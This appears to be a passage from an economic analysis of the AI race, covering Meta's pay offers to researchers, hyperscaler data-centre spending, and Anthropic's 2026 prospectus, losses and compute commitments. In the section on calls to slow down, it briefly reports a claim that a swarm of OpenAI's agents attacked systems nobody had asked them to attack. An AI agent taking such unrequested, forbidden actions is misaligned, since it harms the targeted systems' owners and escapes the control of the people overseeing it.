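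The campaign may also have narrowed the gap by slowing Meta's competitors. OpenAI lost experienced people and had to spend money keeping others. If this slowed OpenAI, Meta gained on it even where Meta's own models got no better. But Anthropic, which had the top model in the comparison by late 2026, was recruiting much faster than it was losing people, so any such effect on it was small.

### Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

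Ars Technica compared Deitke's package with pay on earlier scientific projects of national importance. The package "shattered every historical precedent" Ars Technica could find, according to PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker*. According to details reproduced on Slashdot, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, earned about $10,000 in 1943 ($190,865 in 2025 dollars), and Neil Armstrong earned about $27,000 a year ($244,639) when he walked on the moon. Deitke's average of $62.5 million a year is 327 times Oppenheimer's inflation-adjusted pay.

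The comparison illustrates well how much some AI researchers earn, but it is a poor measure of urgency. In it, pay for the moon landing is 28% higher than pay for building an atomic bomb during a world war, even though the bomb was more urgent.

Pay stayed low in those projects for reasons unrelated to their importance. Many scientists regarded war work as a duty, and the alternative for young men was often military service. Only the government was building a bomb or sending people to the moon, so no other American employer could compete to hire Oppenheimer or Armstrong. Neither man could receive shares in his project, whereas Meta can pay its researchers partly in shares, which are a claim on its future profits. The governments of the time showed urgency by building factories and employing large numbers of people.

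If a government took over frontier AI research and became its only buyer, researchers' pay could fall sharply even as the race with another country intensified.

### What a bid from a follower measures

A company that is behind may have to pay more for the same researcher, because researchers doubt it will win. Part of what Meta offered was therefore compensation for joining a laboratory with disappointing models. OpenAI could want a researcher just as much and offer less, so differences in pay between companies don't measure differences in determination. Contest models differ on whether a company that is behind should compete harder or give up, and Meta evidently chose to compete harder.

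A simple calculation shows what its bids can reveal. Let V be the value to Meta of being at the frontier instead of behind, and d the amount by which it thinks a recruit raises its chance of getting there. Ignoring anything else the recruit might do for the company, the most it should offer is

maximum offer = d × V

An offer of $250 million makes sense if the recruit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance and V is at least $250 billion, or if the recruit adds 1 percentage point and V is at least $25 billion. The offer alone can't show which of these Meta believed. Either value of V would be a modest fraction of the company's $1.8 trillion market value.

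V could also be the value of protecting Meta's existing business, rather than of building superintelligence. Advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and the company was already using AI to choose which posts and advertisements people saw. It could lose a great deal if competitors' AI products drew users away from Facebook and Instagram, even if nobody ever built superintelligence. The offers are best read as one firm's estimate of how much it would lose by staying behind. Meta had better information than most outsiders when it made that estimate, but it had also just misjudged Llama 4.

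## Data-centre spending by the largest technology companies

Meta and its competitors have spent far more on data centres than on offers to researchers. Capital expenditure is the largest sum in the debate about an AI race and one of the easiest to check, since listed companies report it every quarter. The companies' reasons for spending so much are harder to establish. Customers are waiting for capacity, suppliers are charging more, and investors have so far supplied the money, so the total could have risen substantially without any race.

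### Eight times as much in six years

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these yearly totals:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

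Vanguard labels the last figure actual spending, but part of it must be a forecast, because the companies had reported spending for only nine months of the year. Spending fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 60% of the seven-year total falls in 2025 and 2026.

Fitzgerald adds up the four largest companies' reports. His figures for the third quarter of 2026, and for the companies' guidance (their own forecasts for the calendar year), are in billions of dollars:

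| Company | Third quarter | Change on a year earlier | Guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | 140+ (his estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | +84% | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Most of this money has already been spent, unlike the laboratories' purchase commitments. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, and their January guidance turned out to be too low. A single quarter's spending can still be misleading. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects to spend just over $50 billion in the fourth quarter, so it had spent about $120 billion by September. Subtracting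 that, Alphabet's $132 billion and Meta's $86 billion from Fitzgerald's $515 billion total leaves about $177 billion for Amazon. Amazon's guidance therefore leaves only about $43 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Amazon either brought some purchases forward or will exceed its guidance.

Other totals differ because they cover different companies and periods. Reuters' $556.9 billion for the first nine months covers five companies, and Fitzgerald's $515 billion covers four. The analysts' forecast of $794 billion for 2026 and Vanguard's $777 billion probably include Oracle, which would explain most of the gap between them and the four companies' guidance. Oracle plans to spend $90–95 billion in the financial year ending in May 2027, so its figure can't simply be added to the others.

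Spending totals also differ in how they treat leases. Under a finance lease, a company uses equipment for much of its working life and pays in instalments. Some totals count the equipment's whole value when the lease begins. Meta (2026) counts only the instalments of principal it has paid, and some analysts leave leases out. The choice hardly affects Amazon's third-quarter figure, which is $77.3 billion without leases. It has a large effect on Microsoft's growth. Microsoft's total including leases rose by 30% in a year, while its cash spending roughly doubled, to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The two rates differ because Microsoft had leased much more of its new equipment the year before. Both are correct for the quarter, so someone comparing the companies' determination could rank Microsoft last or level with Amazon and Alphabet, depending on which rate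 they use.

### Beyond the big five

The usual totals also include things that aren't data centres. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. By Fitzgerald's figures, the cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending, or 65%.

Companies other than the hyperscalers also account for much of AI investment. If Vanguard's $159 billion for 2022 is the right amount to subtract in Goldman Sachs' method, the hyperscalers' AI investment in 2026 comes to roughly $635 billion, which leaves more than a third of the bank's $1 trillion world total to others. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis for German investors, puts SpaceX's spending for the year at $85.6 billion, using the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast,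 and that of the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius at $38 billion and $27 billion. SpaceX's figure presumably includes rockets, but the company also owns the AI developer xAI and rents data-centre capacity to Google and Anthropic.

Chinese companies spend far less than American companies, so the American companies are investing much more than they would need to match Chinese spending. Goldman Sachs' estimates leave about $420 billion of AI investment outside the United States, but this includes American companies' foreign data centres and Korean firms' investment, so China's share must be well below that. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese cloud companies, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it later said it would add to the plan. Amazon spent one and a half times that $53 billion in the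 third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Can customer demand explain it?

At first sight capital expenditure has outrun demand. AWS doubled its capital expenditure in a year, while its sales grew by 39%. But a company that needs capacity in proportion to its sales has to invest in proportion to the *increase* in sales. A bakery that sells 10 more loaves a day this year and 20 more next year needs twice as many new ovens next year, even if its total sales have barely changed. Economists call this the accelerator principle:

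investment = v × (sales this year − sales last year)

where v is the capacity needed for each dollar of sales. The test is therefore whether the yearly increase in cloud sales has grown as fast as capital expenditure. The Greek news site Reporter.gr (2025) gives cloud growth rates for the third quarter of 2025. Combined with the 2026 results, they imply these increases in quarterly sales:

| Cloud business | Increase to third quarter of 2025 | Increase to third quarter of 2026 | Second increase as a multiple of the first | Capital expenditure as a multiple of the year before |
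|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $5.5 billion | $13.0 billion | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Google Cloud | $3.8 billion | $15.6 billion | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Microsoft Azure | $6.4 billion | $10.8 billion | 1.7 | 1.3 with leases, 2.0 without |

The capital expenditure is for AWS alone in the first row and for the whole company in the other two. On this crude test, cloud demand is enough to explain the rise at Amazon and Alphabet, and probably at Microsoft. The test does not account for the replacement of old machines or the delay between buying a chip and renting it out. Some of Google Cloud's new revenue also came from selling chips, which requires no data centre.

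Google Cloud had a $561 billion backlog of signed contracts, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record*, and AWS's backlog had more than doubled to $578 billion. Microsoft's backlog, which also includes its other business contracts, was $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. Microsoft's new orders fell by 12%, but the quarter used for comparison had included one very large Azure contract. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply.

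However, sales are an unreliable measure of demand during a shortage. If customers use every chip as soon as a company installs it, sales depend on how much the company has built. Higher spending then leads to higher sales, whatever the company's reason for spending.

Some of the cloud customers are also competing to build advanced AI. Oracle has a backlog of about $664 billion, much of it from a few AI customers such as OpenAI and Meta. Amazon (2026) lists new AWS contracts with both companies. Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of cloud deals and infrastructure purchases. Those deals may be part of its attempt to catch up with the leading laboratories.

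Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by customer demand. The company has no cloud business comparable with those of the other three, and its revenue grew by 26% while its capital expenditure grew by 80%. Some of its chips already earn money. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li credited AI models with increasing the time people spent on Instagram and the rate at which advertisements led to sales. But she also said the most important use of the new capacity would be to run personal and business agents for billions of people, and most of that demand did not exist yet.

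### Dearer memory

In April 2026 Meta (2026) raised its capital spending guidance for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to extra data-centre costs for later years. Zuckerberg singled out "memory pricing" when he explained the increase to investors.

The midpoint of the range rose by $10 billion, and at least $5 billion of that covered higher prices for things Meta had already planned to buy. A chart of the guidance would have shown an 8% increase that was mostly inflation. Prices explain much less of the rise since 2025, when Meta spent $72.2 billion according to Gerut (2026). The midpoint of the October guidance is $140 billion, about $68 billion more, and $5–10 billion is only 7–15% of that increase. This share is a minimum, since the original guidance may already have allowed for some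 price rises. Meta gives no price index for its purchases, so the full split between price and quantity is unknown.

Memory makers have benefited from the shortage. Techzine reports that revenue at SK Hynix, a Korean manufacturer, grew by 198%, and that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. The hyperscalers account for a large part of the demand, which makes it harder to identify rivalry in their spending. When Amazon orders more memory, the price rises for Meta, and Meta's spending may rise too if it still needs the same number of chips. This would look like a positive reaction coefficient in the statistics, even though Meta would only be paying more for the same chips and would probably prefer that Amazon had not increased its order.

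### Borrowing to build

For most of the boom the companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. It left out new leases because they involve little cash at signing. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, cash capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. The ratio between them therefore rose by

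1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38

or 38% a year. At that rate, companies that spend 72% of their cash flow on investment will be spending all of it a year later. Epoch AI's trend lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026, which is when Reuters found that it happened.

The forecast was less accurate for individual companies. It predicted that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's had already turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's followed in the third, at minus $2.1 billion. Alphabet's third-quarter figure of minus $9.1 billion included a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, but it would have been negative without the fine. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, even though its operating cash flow grew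 by 29% to $168.3 billion. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion for the quarter.

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Its long-term debt rose to $125.1 billion from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026).

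The order of events suggests that cheap capital did not cause the boom. The companies first increased spending out of their own cash, and needed outside money only when that ran short. Alphabet also held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it could have kept building for some time without borrowing. Capital matters more from now on. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, spending could fall sharply even though the companies remain just as eager to beat one another.

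### The fear of building too little

Executives have often said they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

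Statements like these are evidence of rivalry only up to a point, because a company without rivals might say the same. Suppose a company must choose its capacity before it knows demand. Each unit it lacks costs it u in lost profit, and each unit that stands idle costs it o. It should keep adding capacity until

probability that demand is no higher than capacity = u / (u + o)

If each missing unit of capacity costs a company $4 and each idle unit costs $1, the company should build enough to meet demand in 80% of cases. It will usually have spare capacity, and it will reasonably consider underinvesting the greater risk. Pichai also said that Alphabet could use spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business, which would reduce the cost of idle capacity.

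Rivalry raises the cost of having too little computing capacity. A customer who can't get chips from Google may sign with Microsoft for years, and a laboratory that falls behind may lose its best people. Suppose an unused unit of capacity costs $1. If rivalry raises the cost of a missing unit from $4 to $9, the company should build enough to meet demand in 90% of cases instead of 80%. So rivalry adds to spending, but readers can't tell from the executives' statements how much of the cost of a shortage comes from rivalry.

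Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason in October 2026. He called the expansion a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said it might have been more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. He didn't say whether Amazon would build more slowly if Microsoft and Google did, so his remarks don't establish whether competition with them is driving Amazon's spending.

### Raising guidance in the same weeks

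The companies' announcements look like a bidding contest. In October 2025 all four raised their spending plans in the same round of results. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion for the year, when analysts had expected less than $120 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Amazon announced its $200 billion plan the same month. In July Alphabet raised its guidance again, and about a week later Amazon added $20 billion to its plan and Meta raised the low end of its range, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

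All four companies close their books at the end of the same months and publish results a few weeks later, so any changes of plan tend to come out together. Amazon could not easily have planned a $20 billion expansion in the week after Alphabet's announcement, because sites, power and chips take a long time to arrange. The companies had also been watching the same customers and paying the same suppliers. When Meta (2025) warned of higher spending in October 2025, it explained that its need for compute had grown since the previous quarter, which could have been equally true of the others. As with the military budgets before 1914, it is hard to tell whether the companies were responding to each other or to the same conditions.

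The guidance from October 2026 fits the bidding story less well. Meta reported first and raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. A week later Microsoft lowered its guidance by the same amount, and Alphabet and Amazon left theirs unchanged. Microsoft's cut came from late deliveries by suppliers and had nothing to do with its rivals' plans. Researchers need an independent cause like this, or like the Russian harvests after 1909, to test whether rivals react to a change in spending. But $5 billion is less than 1% of the four companies' combined guidance, so any reaction would be too small to distinguish from other changes.

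A proper statistical test would estimate something like

growth in A's spending = α + β × (growth in A's demand) + ρ × (earlier growth in B's spending) + γ × (rise in chip prices) + error

where ρ measures the reaction to a rival. Neither Goldman Sachs nor Epoch AI attempts this; both measure how much companies spend and how they pay for it. Gan's model doesn't help either, since it takes the growth of compute as given. Quarterly data since mid-2023 would give 13 observations for each of four companies, and because the same events affect all four, the real amount of information is well below 52 observations. The demand term would also have to exclude orders from laboratories that are racing. Even a clearly positive ρ could mean that A had treated B's spending as a hint about future demand, in the way that a shopkeeper might order more umbrellas after seeing the shop next door do so.

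### October 2026: investors object

Shareholders began to resist in the autumn. Meta's shares fell about 7% the day after its October report. On 29 October Alphabet's fell 12.6%, erasing almost $500 billion in market value, the second-largest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* (2026). Amazon's fell up to 7% in after-hours trading that evening, after it spent about $20 billion more in the quarter than analysts expected, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, and its shares rose more than 4%.

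Investors' reactions to these reports can't be attributed to spending alone, because the reports also contained other news. Alphabet missed its revenue and profit forecasts, and its search advertising grew more slowly. Amazon's advertising sales also disappointed, while Azure grew faster than Microsoft's investors had hoped. In July, investors had welcomed Amazon's results even though it raised its guidance by $20 billion. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, judged that investors were more worried about how companies would finance the spending than about demand. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes investors as afraid both that companies would overspend and that they would fall behind rivals by spending too little.

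Alphabet still expects its capital expenditure to increase significantly in 2027, and Jassy expects Amazon's to be "meaningfully more". Managers who keep increasing spending despite such losses to their shareholders may fear what a competitor will do if they stop. The fall in Alphabet's share price reduced the combined fortunes of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, by about $60 billion.

But managers would also persist if they expected high returns, and they know more about their order books than shareholders do. Operating profit has already risen in a year from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at AWS, and has more than tripled to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud. These profits somewhat overstate the return on the investment, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, which Alphabet puts at about six years. Around $33 billion of Alphabet's third-quarter spending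 went on servers and networking equipment, which will reduce its profits by about $5.5 billion a year. Much of the spending for 2026 has therefore not yet been deducted from profits.

Existing contracts and voting control can also explain why companies keep spending. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that hadn't started, so it can't stop just because its shares fall. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his votes, and the company is creating a class of non-voting shares to raise money without weakening that control. He can therefore ignore shareholders for longer than most chief executives, whatever his reasons for spending. Continued spending after a company's own orders had weakened would help distinguish fear of rivals from confidence in returns, but orders hadn't weakened at any of the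 three cloud companies.

### How much of the compute goes to research

The same data centre can be used to train a frontier model, answer questions from the public, choose advertisements or run a retailer's stock system. Only training and the experiments that precede it contribute directly to a race to advanced AI, although the other uses help to pay for this work.

The companies say more about what they buy than about what they use it for. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Microsoft puts about three-quarters of its capital expenditure into short-lived assets such as memory chips and storage. The companies mostly rank their uses rather than giving amounts. Amazon puts the largest share of its spending into AWS, which rents machines to others, and Meta considers running agents more important than training. Alphabet's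 finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that most of the company's 2026 spending would go towards compute for Google DeepMind and cloud customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, but she gave no percentage for either.

OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, about 2.5% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year. As a rough estimate, if five laboratories had each spent as much, research would have come to about an eighth of the total. This probably understates the share of working chips devoted to research. Laboratories pay for rented chips year by year, while the owners pay the full price at the start. Many of the chips bought in 2025 were also not yet running, and OpenAI may have rented research capacity from other companies. Still, the true share would have to be four times the estimate for research to account for half.

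In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a loss of $7.66 billion on central activities, mainly because of AI research and development. The loss was equivalent to 15% of its capital expenditure in the quarter. The comparison is loose, since the loss includes researchers' pay and only a fraction of the price of the chips they use, but it also suggests that research accounts for a minority of spending. The best available figures put research at roughly 10–20% of the total, with the rest going to customers, the companies' own products and ordinary cloud work. Research and total spending can therefore change independently. For example, research could double its share of compute without any change in capital expenditure.

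How a company allocates scarce chips may be more revealing than its total spending. Hood said that Microsoft's engineers had freed some capacity by using its processors more efficiently, and that this went to Foundry, the platform on which customers build AI applications. Alphabet appears to have the opposite priority. According to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of its July earnings call, frontier AI development gets the company's compute before Search, YouTube and Cloud do. To serve large cloud customers, Alphabet rents capacity from outside suppliers such as SpaceX, which Ashkenazi expects to reduce profit margins in the near term. A cloud company that cared only about this year's customers would give them its own, cheaper chips first. Alphabet is accepting lower margins to keep its researchers supplied, though it also sells its AI chips to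 other companies and supplies Anthropic, a competitor.

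## Anthropic's accounts in its 2026 share prospectus

The hyperscalers publish what they spend on data centres but very little about how much of the computing goes to research. Anthropic has disclosed more, in a 335-page prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and in third-quarter results added a week later. Most of the attention went to a loss of $80.7 billion in six months and commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute. Neither figure measures what Anthropic has spent on the race, because the loss comes mostly from an accounting rule and more than 90% of the commitments fall due over a year later.

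### Compute, staff and research

The main figures for the first half of the year appear in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimated the amounts for free access and research. They are in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
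| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| – serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| – free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| – training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |
| Net loss | 13.0 | 80.7 |

Anthropic's compute costs nearly quadrupled in a year but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, although revenue grew by 47% to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

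Higher spending on compute explains most of that reversal. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports an additional $5 billion of computing costs in the third quarter and a fall in revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic's revenue was $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute. For that ratio to fall, third-quarter spending must have exceeded $8 billion, so the $5 billion was presumably an increase over the second quarter, which would bring the third-quarter total to about $10.6 billion.

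Staff costs in the same quarter were about a sixth of that, even with shares included. Doubling the cash pay of all Anthropic's employees for a year would cost about a quarter of what the company spends on compute in three months, so even an intense bidding war for researchers would add little to its total costs.

The most useful disclosure for judging the race is how Anthropic divided its compute. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from about 52% a year earlier. Anthropic states that customers wanted more compute than it had. Serving them brought in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute, so a company interested only in this year's sales would have moved some compute from research to serving customers.

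This is consistent with a race, but a company without close rivals might also give up sales now for a better product later. Anthropic's share can't be compared with the 50% that Gan assumed for racing laboratories. It looks higher, but it includes safety research, which Gan counts separately, and everyday use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff.

### Why a rising valuation produced a loss

Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for the right to take 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, that right is worth $3 billion. The company has paid out no money, but the note still counts as a debt, so accountants record the extra $2 billion as a loss, as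 Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

The charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, growing as Anthropic's valuation climbed. Cash flows were much smaller. Mowshowitz notes that by the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held about $131.7 billion. Over five years it had spent $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources.

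Including the $80.7 billion in a chart of race spending would therefore greatly exaggerate the amount and get the timing wrong. The charge grows when investors become more optimistic, and it would turn into a gain if the valuation fell, regardless of what Anthropic was spending on chips. The same revaluation can appear as a profit in an investor's accounts. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

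### How binding are the compute commitments?

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different contracts and dates. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported about $450 billion for cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable. Reuters found $518 billion of cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in a September draft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the amended prospectus, all purchases and leases total $895.4 billion. Mint lists a further $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed sums.

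Tom's Hardware went through the contracts that Anthropic names:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to 2033 | Only for breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to 2036 | Only for breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
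| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | to 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | to 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and other providers of Google's chips | $125–150 billion | delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| AMD | over $20 billion expected | from 2027 | Only for breach by AMD, but no fixed sum |

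Anthropic must pay about $480 billion of this, or 60%, if its suppliers keep their side of the contracts. The SpaceX deal is much less binding than its size suggests, because Anthropic would owe roughly $9 billion for the notice period at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

A fixed contract is better evidence of what a company expects than a yearly budget, which it can cut the following year. Suppose $100 billion of compute will bring in $150 billion if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, and let p be the chance of strong demand. A company that must pay in full either way should sign only if

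150p − 100 > 0

which means that p must be above two-thirds. If it can instead cancel for $10 billion once it sees that demand is weak, it should sign if

50p − 10(1 − p) > 0

and a chance of just over one in six is enough. By this reasoning, the contracts with Google and Amazon reveal far more confidence than the one with SpaceX.

They also show roughly how much growth Anthropic expects. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. It needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that misjudging the growth rate by a year could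 bankrupt the company.

Commitments also show investment plans earlier than spending does. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its 2026 compute bill largely reflects decisions made in 2025 or earlier. Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments falls due within twelve months, so a yearly budget would leave out the rest.

But Anthropic may be less confident than its contracts suggest. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, a small fraction of what it has promised. If demand collapsed, it couldn't pay, and its suppliers and their lenders would bear much of the loss. A company that can pass on losses may sign even when it thinks the odds are below two-thirds. The contracts also reflect confidence in sales, which could grow enormously without AI that can do most skilled intellectual work.

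### The same money in several accounts

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its largest investors. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic has committed to pay the two companies at least $224.5 billion for compute.

Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic uses the money to rent computing power from Google, and Google spends the rent on chips. An analyst who adds up the investment, the rent and the capital expenditure gets $30 billion, but Google has bought only $10 billion of chips. Capital expenditure is the right measure of how much the industry is building, and Anthropic's compute costs are a better measure of its own effort, but adding the two counts some of the same machines twice.

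Leasing also causes the same spending to be recorded more than once. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of the debt. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the debt is spread across the filings of four other companies. Anthropic's commitments also include the rent. Broadcom has since announced another such deal, worth $63 billion.

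Amazon and Google have invested or promised $76 billion in Anthropic, about a third of what it has committed to pay them. Critics call these arrangements circular, but the rest of the money has to come from customers or other investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost twice its whole compute bill, though 48% of that revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces.

These arrangements make it harder to tell who is responding to whom. A large order from Anthropic adds to its commitments and may lead Google to build more. In the statistics, this could look like Google matching a competitor's spending when it is only filling that competitor's order.

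### Calls to slow down

About six weeks before the filing, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI models. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then agreeing on limits to the pace of progress among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own.

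Yet the business plan in the prospectus relies on AI that improves AI. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The company also warns that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some critics see hypocrisy or self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation he wants would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. That is about half a percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its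 third-quarter rate.

The other reading is that Anthropic can't slow down alone. Companies hesitate to limit their models for fear of losing ground, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, so a slowdown needs co-operation between rivals. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks it also helps Anthropic persuade other companies to adopt safer practices.

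On both readings, Anthropic would spend heavily while calling for everyone to slow down, so its spending doesn't show which is right. Karpf's argument about the listing is weaker than it looks, because a delay would have cost Anthropic money without necessarily slowing anyone else. Holding back at a financial loss when rivals had promised nothing would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic did delay the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month, but to protect its technology from theft, which is also in its commercial interest.

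Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. Companies that are behind have little reason to support a slowdown that only preserves the leader's advantage, so this support is some evidence that these leaders feel trapped in a race too. But regulation might protect their established companies, and President Trump's rejection of a slowdown meant they could support one with little risk that it would happen.

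Large compute commitments are compatible with a slowdown. Amodei's version allows training to continue, and Anthropic could use more of its machines for customers or safety research. But the fixed payments make slowing down more expensive, because Anthropic owes them whether or not it has a new model to attract customers.

### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and ended the day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering brought the company about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares added $26 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. More of Anthropic's money therefore now comes from companies that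 will receive some of it back as payment.

The proceeds and what Anthropic held at the end of September total about $237 billion, more than three times the commitments due within a year. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have to slow down soon for lack of cash.

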